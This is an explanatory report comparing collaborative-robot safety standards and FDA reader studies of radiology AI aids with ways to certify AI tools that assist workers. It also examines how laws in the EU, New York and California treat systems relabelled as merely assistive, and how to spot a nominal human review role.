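The manufacturer can still test a good deal about the robot alone, including whether the emergency stop works, how long the arm takes to stop and how far it moves in that time. It can also test whether functions such as speed limiting are reliable enough for an integrator to depend on. Nelson Shea says the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

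The manufacturer can also show that a robot is small and weak. Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the thresholds for the new Class I as a mass of up to 10 kilograms, a force of up to 50 N and a speed of up to 250 millimetres per second. That force is below every force limit in the table above. But if a Class I robot pressed a point of 0.2 square centimetres into the back of someone's hand with 50 N, the pressure would be 250 N/cm², well over the limit. So nobody can declare even a Class I robot safe for contact without knowing what it holds.

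The paperwork in the European Union follows the same division. DGUV explains that the robot maker supplies a declaration of incorporation, which covers a component. The integrator assesses the risks of the complete system, declares that it conforms to the law, and puts its own name and the CE mark on it, because the robot maker's nameplate is not enough. The integrator must also give the customer the force and pressure values for each expected contact. The integrator signs the declaration itself, so this is not strictly certification, although an outside body could repeat the measurements.

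Some companies buy a robot and assemble the installation themselves. Nelson Shea warns that they may not realize that Part 2 applies to them. Its requirements apply to the integration, whatever kind of company does it.

In Germany, the employer must also assess the risks of each workplace and arrange regular inspections, which DGUV says should happen every year. DGUV's advice on operating instructions includes using operators with enough training and experience and keeping other people out of the shared area. ISO 10218 covers only working adults in industrial workplaces, so a factory could not rely on it to justify letting school groups walk among the robots.

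DGUV also lists what can change the contact forces after installation: a rebuilt application, a new program, new parts, a crash or repair, and wear in the joints or brakes. Any of these is a reason to check the forces again. After wear or a repair, the robot's internal tests or a few reference measurements may be enough.

### Whether cobots collaborate

An application can meet all the contact limits even if the worker beside the robot only presses a button. *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) reports interviews with nine manufacturing experts about how companies used cobots. The experts described most applications as low-level interaction, such as pressing start and stop buttons. Companies rarely moved the robots flexibly between jobs, and the experts thought that doing so, or collaborating more closely, required traditional robotics skills. According to a later dissertation on software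 for programming cobots, they often serve as cheap automation because workers lack skills. Nine interviews can't establish how common this is, but they do show that removing the fence doesn't by itself give the worker a larger part in the job.

The effects of cobots vary even within one industry. *Boundary Crossings* (Pietrykowski and Folster, 2019) studied three car-production firms that had introduced cobots to address problems such as labour shortages, poor quality and waste. The cobots displaced some of the tasks through which workers exercised control, but they also increased workers' control. Which of these happened depended partly on how each workplace was structured.

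More recently, Öborn, Palm and colleagues interviewed 21 people in Sweden for *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work*. The interviewees worked at a hydraulics workshop, a university laboratory and the restaurants of an amusement park. All three workplaces had introduced robots to reduce physical strain, and the robots generally did. They also created new work, because someone had to fill boxes for the workshop robot, keep the laboratory robot supplied and free the restaurant robots when they got stuck.

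In the laboratory, the robots opened and sorted samples, which freed some time for staff to help colleagues and talk. But the number of samples kept growing, and one employee no longer noticed any time saved. The manager said staff could choose whether to use the robots, but anyone who complained about the workload would be told to use them. Managers at the workshop and the restaurants also hoped to save on staff. A café worker who no longer had a reason to walk to the kitchen described standing alone for almost ten hours a day.

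These studies are small, and researchers chose the workplaces because they had robots. The restaurant robots also fall outside ISO 10218 because they carried trays among the public. Still, the Swedish results are hard to describe with one label, because the same robot could reduce the strain on a worker's back, speed up the work and leave the worker with fewer people to talk to.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

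If AI certification followed the robot standard, the provider of the support tool would be responsible for the tool as a component, and the broadband company would be responsible for the complete setup. The provider could certify error rates on particular kinds of complaint, or a confirmation step that nobody else can switch off. The company would have to test the tool with its own agents, instructions and staffing, and test again when it changed any of them. It could not use the provider's certificate to justify giving agents twenty seconds for each draft, just as a factory can't use the robot maker's nameplate to justify a sharp bracket.

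Certifying the application gives the duty to whoever makes the choices that affect the result, which is the most useful part of the comparison with robots. It would burden small companies, though. Many deployers write their own instructions for a general-purpose model, which makes them integrators, and few have anyone who knows how to run a trial.

The provider's figures would also be less useful than a robot maker's. An integrator can use a formula to calculate a safe gap from the robot's stopping time and distance, but there is no such formula for calculating the joint accuracy of an agent and a tool from their separate accuracies.

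Robot inspectors also have a measuring device that substitutes for a person far more reliably than simulated users do in tests of AI. DGUV reports that changing the device's spring altered the force readings only slightly. If the robot can't reach the head or neck, an inspector may therefore be able to use the 75 N spring for every other body part, as the worst case. Testing AI with a worst-case user would not make up for the unreliable simulations. The worst support agent approves every draft unread, so a trial with that agent would measure only the tool.

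The standards also have a different purpose. The 2016 specification defined collaborative operation only as a robot system and an operator working in a shared space. The 2025 edition deals mainly with injury. It also covers some ergonomics, as shown by the table of legal requirements in the British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025). But the standard sets no requirements for workers' skill or pay, or for which tasks they keep.

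Anyone writing a standard for augmentation would have to settle those questions without a physical threshold to start from. The researchers who dispute the contact limits at least measure the same thing in the same units. Workers and employers both want to avoid crushed hands, but they may not agree on whether resolving 10% more complaints is worth a 5-point fall in agents' unaided test scores.

DGUV, which represents the insurers that cover workplace accidents in Germany, commissioned the Mainz pain study. Because these insurers pay for injuries, they have a reason to find out how hard a robot can safely press on a hand. No insurer has to pay when a support agent's knowledge of billing loses its value, so somebody else would have to fund the equivalent research.

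Robot standards can change slowly. ISO's revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), but the force needed to bruise a person's hand didn't change in that time. A robot cell also changes less often than software does, and rechecking it takes less work. In a well-designed application, an inspector may need to measure only a few selected contacts between robot and person, whereas retesting support agents' skills could take hundreds of people.

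## How medical image-reading aids are tested with their readers

Robot standards deal mainly with injuries, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already asks whether some products make their users better at their jobs. For several kinds of software that help clinicians read X-rays and other scans, federal rules require test results showing that readers perform better with the software. No other established practice comes as close to certifying uplift, meaning an improvement in the user's own performance.

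The FDA calls its decision a clearance, not a certificate. In the usual route, 510(k), the provider shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

### The declared role decides the evidence

What a provider has to prove depends on what it says the software is for. The first four rows below summarise the rules for radiology software in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

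| Declared role | What the software does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks areas that may be abnormal | Readers perform better with it |
| Diagnosis | Characterises a lesion, such as how suspicious it is | Readers perform better with it |
| Detection and diagnosis | Both of the above | Readers detect or diagnose better with it |
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to urgent scans | Urgent scans get attention sooner, for example |
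| Reading alone | Gives a result without a clinician's reading | The software is accurate by itself |

Providers in the first four categories also have to report how the software performs alone, but for the first three, these results don't replace the evidence about readers.

The last row covers products such as LumineticsCore, which IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* describes as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. It checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Its main trial, which Abràmoff and colleagues published in 2018, enrolled 900 patients at primary care clinics. The software correctly identified 87% of those with the disease and 91% of those without it. The trial did not measure whether the software improved a clinician's reading, because the software works without a clinician reading the photographs.

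A declared role also limits what the software may do. Triage software can't point to a place on the scan or remove scans from the queue, and clinicians still read every scan in the normal way. Detection software must not replace a radiologist's review. Two products with similar algorithms could therefore need different evidence.

In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt these four types of radiology device from review when the provider already had a clearance for a similar device. It said that software that finds lesions needs different test methods from software that scores a lesion the user has selected. It also reported that, for one type of device, it had first put on hold every application that it cleared over several years, partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of those providers had been through the process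 before, so a good record with one product does not seem to be enough reason to skip testing the next.

### A multi-reader multi-case study, step by step

The usual test for a detection aid is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which the same clinicians read the same scans with and without the software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends but does not require this design. Health authorities often expect a fully crossed version, where every reader reads every case, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*.

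The provider first writes down the hypothesis, the statistical analysis and what will count as success. It then collects old scans whose correct diagnosis can be established, for example from a biopsy. The proportion of scans showing disease is usually far higher than a clinic would see. If five in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, every reader would otherwise have to read mammograms from about 13,000 women for the test to include 65 cancers.

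Next, the provider recruits readers who resemble the intended users and trains them. If clinicians will consult the software while they read, each reader takes part in two sessions, one with the software and one without. The FDA recommends a washout period of at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the scans. The provider randomises the order of the cases and the sessions, because readers might otherwise do better in the second session through practice alone. If clinicians will consult the software only after their own reading, readers can instead give an answer, see the software's marks and answer again in the same session.

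For each scan, readers make a decision, such as whether to recall the patient, and rate how suspicious the scan looks. Researchers use the decisions to calculate sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom readers flag, and specificity, the share of healthy patients whom they do not flag. They use the ratings to calculate the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a reader rates a random diseased scan as more suspicious than a random healthy one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. It is useful because an aid could raise sensitivity by making readers recall more people, without making them better at telling sick from healthy.

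The analysis then has to allow for differences between readers as well as between cases. In simplified form, the margin of error for the average gain is:

margin = 1.96 × √(r²/R + c²/N)

R is the number of readers and N is the number of cases. The gain's variation between readers is measured by r, and its variation between cases by c. Suppose r is 0.05, c is 0.2 and the aid raises the average AUC by 0.04.

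| | 18 readers, 300 cases | 4 readers, 3,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Readings in each condition | 5,400 | 12,000 |
| Margin of error | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Range for the true gain | 0.008 to 0.072 | −0.010 to 0.090 |

The second study has more than twice as many readings, but its result is compatible with no gain. Having the same four people read more scans tells us a lot about them but very little about whether a fifth would benefit. It would be a mistake to treat each reading as separate evidence about readers in general. The broadband company would make the same mistake if it gave four agents thousands of complaints and treated each complaint as separate evidence about all agents.

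### A chest X-ray aid with 18 readers

A recent example is qXR-Detect, an aid from Qure.ai that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported its February clearance, which also covers a plan for future updates. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records, the aid was tested with 18 readers, made up of radiologists, emergency physicians and family doctors, who read 301 X-rays.

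| Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.847 | 0.872 |
| Score that also depends on marking the right place | 0.689 | 0.751 |
| False positives per image | 0.42 | 0.33 |

The gain in AUC is modest. Given one diseased and one healthy X-ray, readers would rank them correctly about 87 times in 100 with the aid, compared with 85 without it. But 17 of the 18 readers improved on the score for marking the right place, as Innolitics also records. Readers also raised fewer false alarms, so they hadn't simply become more inclined to see disease.

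This is good evidence of uplift for readers and X-rays like those in the study, but not of synergy. In a separate test, the software alone had an AUC of 0.915, higher than the readers achieved with its help. The two tests used different X-rays, and those in the reader study may have been harder, so we can't tell from these figures whether the readers added anything to the software.

With little extra work, a provider could check whether readers using the software do better than the software alone by running it on the readers' own cases. Innolitics' *Lunit INSIGHT DBT (V1.2)*, the record for a breast-imaging aid, includes such a comparison on 258 cases, in which the software scored 0.943 and 15 radiologists averaged 0.898. But the rules don't require readers with an aid to beat the aid alone, so a product can gain clearance even if readers using it do worse than the software would by itself.

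The study also does not test whether readers keep their skills. They use the aid for one session, whereas the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had used theirs for months. A provider could add an unaided retest a year later, but it would have to pay for a test that its product might fail.

Unlike in a clinic, readers in a laboratory study also know that no patient is waiting for their answer, and they soon notice that many of the scans show disease. The FDA's guidance warns that adding diseased cases will probably change how people read. Even under study conditions, AI doesn't always improve accuracy. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which several readers were faster with AI than without it, but no more accurate.

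### Mammography aids in routine use

The history of breast screening shows how much the difference between laboratory and clinic can matter. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998, according to *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Breast Microcalcification on Mammography*. Early CAD programs marked suspicious spots for a radiologist to look at again.

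In a 2003 experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, nineteen radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had been judged normal, including 31 from women who were found to have cancer before their next screening. With CAD software, the radiologists caught 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. Seventeen radiologists found more cancers with CAD, and all nineteen recalled more healthy women.

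Across all the readings, that was about two extra false recalls for each extra cancer found, which many doctors would accept. But a quarter of the women in the experiment had cancer. If five in 1,000 had it, the same changes in the percentages would mean half an extra cancer found and 70 extra false recalls per 1,000 women, or about 140 extra false recalls for each extra cancer found. The calculation is rough because these were unusually difficult cancers that radiologists had already missed once.

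Two large American studies then looked at ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied about 429,000 mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during that time. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009, comparing about 496,000 read with CAD to about 130,000 read without it.

| | Fenton: before CAD | Fenton: after CAD | Lehman: without CAD | Lehman: with CAD |
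|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Neither study found a significant gain in cancer detection. In the first, specificity fell significantly and biopsies rose by about a fifth. In the second, radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without had significantly lower sensitivity when they used it. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so the clinics or patients may have differed in other ways. Still, the studies covered a million mammograms together and would probably have detected a large benefit.

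False marks are one likely explanation. In the 2003 experiment, the software marked 73 of the 89 healthy cases. At that rate, a radiologist screening 1,000 women would see marks on more than 800 healthy ones, and might well learn to dismiss all marks, including the few on actual cancers. Other radiologists may have looked less carefully when there was no mark, although the software failed to mark the cancer in 15 of the 31 cancer cases. These two habits would make radiologists miss different cancers, and a short experiment might end before either habit developed.

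The debate over whether computer-aided detection (CAD) was effective in practice went on for years. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues (2008), in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, acknowledged it but expected CAD to become increasingly important if designers dealt with some neglected issues. In January 2020 the FDA moved mammography detection aids into a less strictly regulated class, as AuntMinnie's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* reported. Providers of these aids must still show that readers improve in testing, but the rule doesn't require them to show that the improvement lasts in clinics.

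Newer software may do better. DeepHealth's *Study shows AI can bring specialist-level breast cancer detection to more patients* describes more than 577,000 mammograms read by 95 radiologists at 109 American sites. General radiologists using a workflow that included the company's software found cancers at rates comparable to those of breast specialists. DeepHealth sells the software, and the result can't be credited to the software alone, but the study is large enough to be a test of routine use.

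### Assisting one reading and replacing another

The strongest evidence for the newer systems comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

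*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for almost 106,000 women. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The table also uses counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

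| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common with fewer human readings. The researchers would tolerate a rate up to 20% higher. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the AI-supported workflow narrowly passed. Because that range includes higher rates, the result does not show that the workflow reduces interval cancers.

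The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the control group's next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the more favourable view that the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

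Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If two readings per woman is the normal load, the average fell to 1.12, which implies that about 88% of mammograms had only one human reader. For those mammograms, the software assisted the first radiologist and replaced the second, so a certifier could correctly label it as either augmentation or automation.

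The trial also can't show how much a radiologist gained from the software, because its control group had pairs of radiologists rather than single radiologists reading without AI.

Similar software can do different jobs in other workflows. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* is about using Transpara, the program used in MASAI, in addition to two radiologists.

| Workflow | What the software does | Radiologists per mammogram |
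|---|---|---|
| Detection aid in the United States | Marks suspicious areas | Usually one |
| Third reader | Adds an opinion to those of two radiologists | Two |
| MASAI | Sorts mammograms and marks suspicious areas | One or two |
| EDITH, a British trial | Takes the place of the second reader | One |
| Vara's autonomous triage | Reports some mammograms as normal | None for those mammograms |

The EDITH trial will include 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The German company Vara already has European certification for its last step, TechRepublic reported in September in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026).

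Evidence from one row of the table may not support another. If an aid used as a third reader misses a cancer, two radiologists can still find it, but if the aid reports mammograms as normal by itself, nobody else looks at them. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers the highest score. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would go to a single radiologist. The risk of missing these cancers is tolerable if the radiologist reads the mammograms carefully, but much larger if a low score encourages a quick glance.

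### Finding out whether the gain lasts

Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice if a change made an aid less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because a radiologist may not learn a patient's true condition until after a misdiagnosis. Radiologists may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one on a screening mammogram. Someone therefore has to collect later diagnoses and match them to the original readings, as the MASAI researchers did for two years.

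The American College of Radiology (2026) wanted any exempted aid to feed results into an independent national registry that would compare hospitals and detect declining performance. Its members also pointed out that American hospitals receive no dedicated payment for this monitoring and that small practices may be unable to do it. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the FDA kept review before sale partly because of the limits of monitoring after sale.

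The College also argued that if only clinicians who can read scans unaided may use an exempted aid, reader studies become less relevant and the FDA could rely on the software's accuracy alone. That would make testing cheaper. But qualified radiologists used CAD for years without finding more cancers, so their qualifications are a weak reason to assume that an accurate aid will help them.

The broadband company could copy the reader study fairly easily. Eighteen agents could handle 300 old complaints twice, with and without the tool, at least four weeks apart. At four minutes a complaint, that is 720 hours of work, which a provider could afford for a billing tool. The follow-up would be harder to copy, because doctors usually find a missed cancer eventually, but a customer who receives £200 too much has no reason to call back. The company would have to pay someone to recheck a random sample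 of complaints every month for as long as it wanted to claim that the tool was helping.

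## How a system can be called assistive without being changed

The evidence the FDA requires for a medical aid depends on the role its provider declares. A provider can therefore sometimes reduce its duties by relabelling the system, which means changing the system's declared role without changing its behaviour.

Suppose the broadband company receives 400 applications for ten support agent jobs. A hiring tool scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and a recruiter interviews the top 40. The provider used to sell the tool as "automated screening" but now sells it as "a recruiter's assistant". The scores haven't changed, and the recruiter still doesn't see the other 360 applications. If the recruiter started reading all 400 before looking at the scores, the new description might be fair, because the recruiter's work would have changed too.

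Several laws give companies a reason to relabel, because they place lighter duties on systems that help a person decide.

| Law | When the duties are lighter | Who judges first | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system has a minor role in the decision and does not profile people | Provider | High-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| US rules on clinical decision support | A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation | Provider | In force, with new guidance since January |
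| New York City Local Law 144 | The tool's output does not dominate the hiring decision | Employer | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California privacy regulations | A person with knowledge and authority reviews the output | Business using the system | In force, with existing users given until 1 January 2027 |

In each case, the company that would have to carry out the duties is the first to judge whether it has them.

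### The EU exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight areas, including employment and education. The provider must then manage risks, check its data, test the system and design it for human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing decisions, and meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

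| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by grade applied for | Labels documents as more or less useful |
| Improves finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| Detects patterns in past decisions | Finds anomalies in a teacher's grading | Infers criteria from past decisions and proposes a new assessment |
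| Preparatory task | Shows a benefits official the relevant law | Recommends an outcome for the case |

Adding a person does not qualify a system for the exemption. The European Commission explains that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that the law already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The hiring tool would also be ineligible because it evaluates people's personal characteristics from their data, which is profiling, and a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The provider couldn't split the tool into small modules and claim the exemption for each, because regulators would assess the combined system.

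Renaming the tool in its terms of service wouldn't help much either. Regulators look at the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. In draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a clause excluding high-risk uses is insufficient if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The consultation ended in July, and the final version was due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

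The provider assesses its own system. Before selling it, the provider must write down the system's intended purpose, why it is on the high-risk list, which condition it meets, and why it does not profile people. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule it, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

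The Commission proposed removing the registration duty in November 2025, but the Council and Parliament kept it after objections from the EU's data protection bodies, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, simplifies what providers have to register and keeps the duty to document the assessment. It also postpones the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet to show how well self-assessment works.

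The EU's idea of a minor role is much narrower than what most people mean by augmentation. If a provider proves that recruiters choose better candidates with its tool, the tool must have changed some of their choices. That proof of uplift is also evidence that the tool materially influences decisions, and it contradicts any claim that the tool has no influence on them. A tool that only saves recruiters time could provide uplift and still count as playing a minor role.

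The exemption can also fail to reflect how a particular office uses a tool. For example, a tool might group applications by applicants' stated years of experience, which looks procedural. If the recruiter opens only the group with the most experience, the grouping determines which applicants are considered. The provider may never have intended this, although a deployer that gives a system a new high-risk purpose can take on a provider's duties.

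### Medical advice that a professional can review

In the United States, a 2016 law excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. A provider of such software does not need FDA clearance to sell it. The software has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in detail:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
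2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations and not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion keeps the mammography and X-ray aids under FDA review, however carefully a radiologist checks their output. Of anything in these laws, the fourth criterion comes closest to testing whether software supports a person's own judgement. The FDA recommends that providers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and what patient information is missing or unusual. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. For example, a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart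 trouble could be acceptable, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours would remain a device.

The FDA still interprets the third criterion as excluding a specific treatment directive. Under the 2026 guidance, however, it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* lists this among the main changes from the 2022 version. The change makes medical sense, since adding bad options to a list doesn't help anyone. It also makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees one recommendation has less to compare it with.

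That criterion is about what the provider intends the software to make possible. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it doesn't generally require a trial of whether doctors actually review the basis for a recommendation or catch mistakes. If a hospital gave doctors 20 seconds for each non-urgent recommendation, the software would still show the explanation, but the doctors wouldn't read it.

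### How much weight a hiring score carries

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose score, classification or recommendation "substantially assists or replaces" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers who use such a tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but does not test whether the tool helps recruiters.

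The city's rules define "substantially assists" more narrowly than the phrase suggests. An employer is covered only if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's decision.

The middle test depends on how the employer counts its criteria. Suppose a company weights the tool's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a written test at 30%. The tool has the most weight, so the law applies. If the company then combines the interview and the written test into one "human assessment" criterion worth 60%, it could argue that the law no longer applies, although every applicant's total stays the same.

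The broadband company would find this argument harder to make, because its tool rejects 360 applicants on their scores alone, before a recruiter has assessed anything.

The most detailed outside check of compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues. Student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might and found 18 bias audits and 13 of the notices the law requires for candidates.

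Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, but the others didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have used it in ways the definition doesn't cover. A few may have posted audits that the students didn't find. If only 10% of these employers had used a covered tool, 18 audits would mean that nearly half of those covered had complied. If 80% had used one, the share would be about 6%. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure is closer, because an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it doesn't have to tell anyone.

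The New York State Comptroller later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews.

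This is stronger evidence of a problem than the missing audits, but the word "potential" matters because the auditors were not ruling on each case. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. An employer that does neither might be exempt, unaware of the law or evading it, and outsiders cannot tell which. The EU's register should help because a provider that claims the exemption has to leave a record that someone can check.

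### What California expects of the person

California's privacy regulations focus on the person instead of the weight of the score. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

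- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse it, along with other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

If any of these is missing, the business generally has to notify people before using the technology, let them opt out in many cases, and explain on request how it was used. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the state's privacy agency dropped that wording before adopting the rules in 2025. A business with a properly involved reviewer therefore doesn't have these duties, even if the reviewer usually follows the score.

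The three conditions describe a real human role better than a job title or an approval button does. A recruiter who doesn't know whether a score of 70 is good fails the first, and one who sees only the score fails the second. But a business can easily write all three into a job description, and an inspector would need logs and interviews to find out whether the employee meets them.

Another set of California rules, on employment discrimination, took effect in October 2025 and covers systems that make decisions or facilitate human decisions. A hiring tool used by a diligent recruiter could fall outside the privacy rules but still be covered by the discrimination rules. A tool's assistive role can therefore exempt it from one law but not another, even within one state.

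### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the company's description of its role in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only a general outline of its method. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

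The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. The rule would not have applied to SCHUFA if the lender alone had made a decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also worried that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA could avoid the rule by saying that the bank decides, and the bank might not know enough about the score to explain it.

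The ruling makes relabelling harder, because a company's legal position can depend on what its customers do with its output. But it doesn't make every score a decision, because the position would be different if a lender gave the score little weight. Courts still have to decide how much reliance counts as strong.

A high refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of reliance. Lenders might refuse 95% of applicants with poor scores because those applicants also have unpaid debts and no income, which a loan officer would have noticed without the score. A tester could check by hiding the score for a random sample of applications. If officers then refused only 60% of similar applicants, the score would be causing many of the refusals.

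### Signs that a human role is nominal

A nominal role exists on paper but hardly affects the result. The laws above suggest several signs of one, each of which can mislead. An inspector could find most of them in a company's records.

The time spent on each case is the easiest thing to measure. A 300-word letter takes about 75 seconds to read, so a support agent who approves it after 20 seconds has probably not read all of it. But a fast approval can be reasonable if the draft is two lines long or the agent is checking only the refund amount. A slow approval proves little, since the agent may have left the window open while doing something else. Comparing the time agents spend on difficult and easy cases is more useful.

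The override rate is the share of outputs that people change or reject. A careful reviewer working with a very accurate system would have a low rate, even though a low rate looks bad. If the tool is wrong in 2% of drafts, a reviewer who overrides only those drafts has a rate of 2%, and so does a reviewer who changes 2% of drafts at random.

| Over 1,000 drafts | Careful agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|
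| Drafts with an error | 20 | 20 |
| Drafts changed | 20 | 20 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 0.4 on average |
| Correct drafts spoiled | 0 | 19.6 on average |

The override rate becomes informative when the inspector also knows how often the system is wrong. If the tool makes mistakes in 20% of drafts and agents change only 1%, they can't be catching more than one in twenty of the faulty drafts. A rule requiring agents to override at least 5% would be a poor response, because agents could meet it by changing good drafts.

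The correctness of the overrides is therefore a better sign, and it can be measured from the same records as the reliance patterns used to measure joint performance. But a very accurate system may make too few mistakes to judge. If one draft in 1,000 is wrong, an inspector would need 50,000 drafts to see 50 errors. The inspector could instead plant 50 drafts with known errors and stop them from reaching customers. If agents catch 45, the estimated catch rate is 90%, give or take about 8 points. Planting too many at once would make agents more alert than usual, so the inspector should spread them over several weeks.

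Hiring is a harder case because there may be no agreed right answer, and the company never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. A recruiter who often overrules the tool and chooses worse people has a real role but not a helpful one. Any override is evidence of control, but only correct overrides are evidence of uplift, so the inspector has to know which sense of augmentation the claim is about.

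An agent may have the authority to disagree with the tool by contract but not in practice. The agent might accept a draft with one click but need a written explanation and a manager's signature to reject it. If a rejection takes ten minutes and agents have a target of eighty complaints a day, few will reject a draft they can tolerate. But a junior agent who can't overrule the tool but can refer a case to a colleague may have real influence. The inspector should check how many referrals succeed and what happens to the targets and bonuses of the people who make them.

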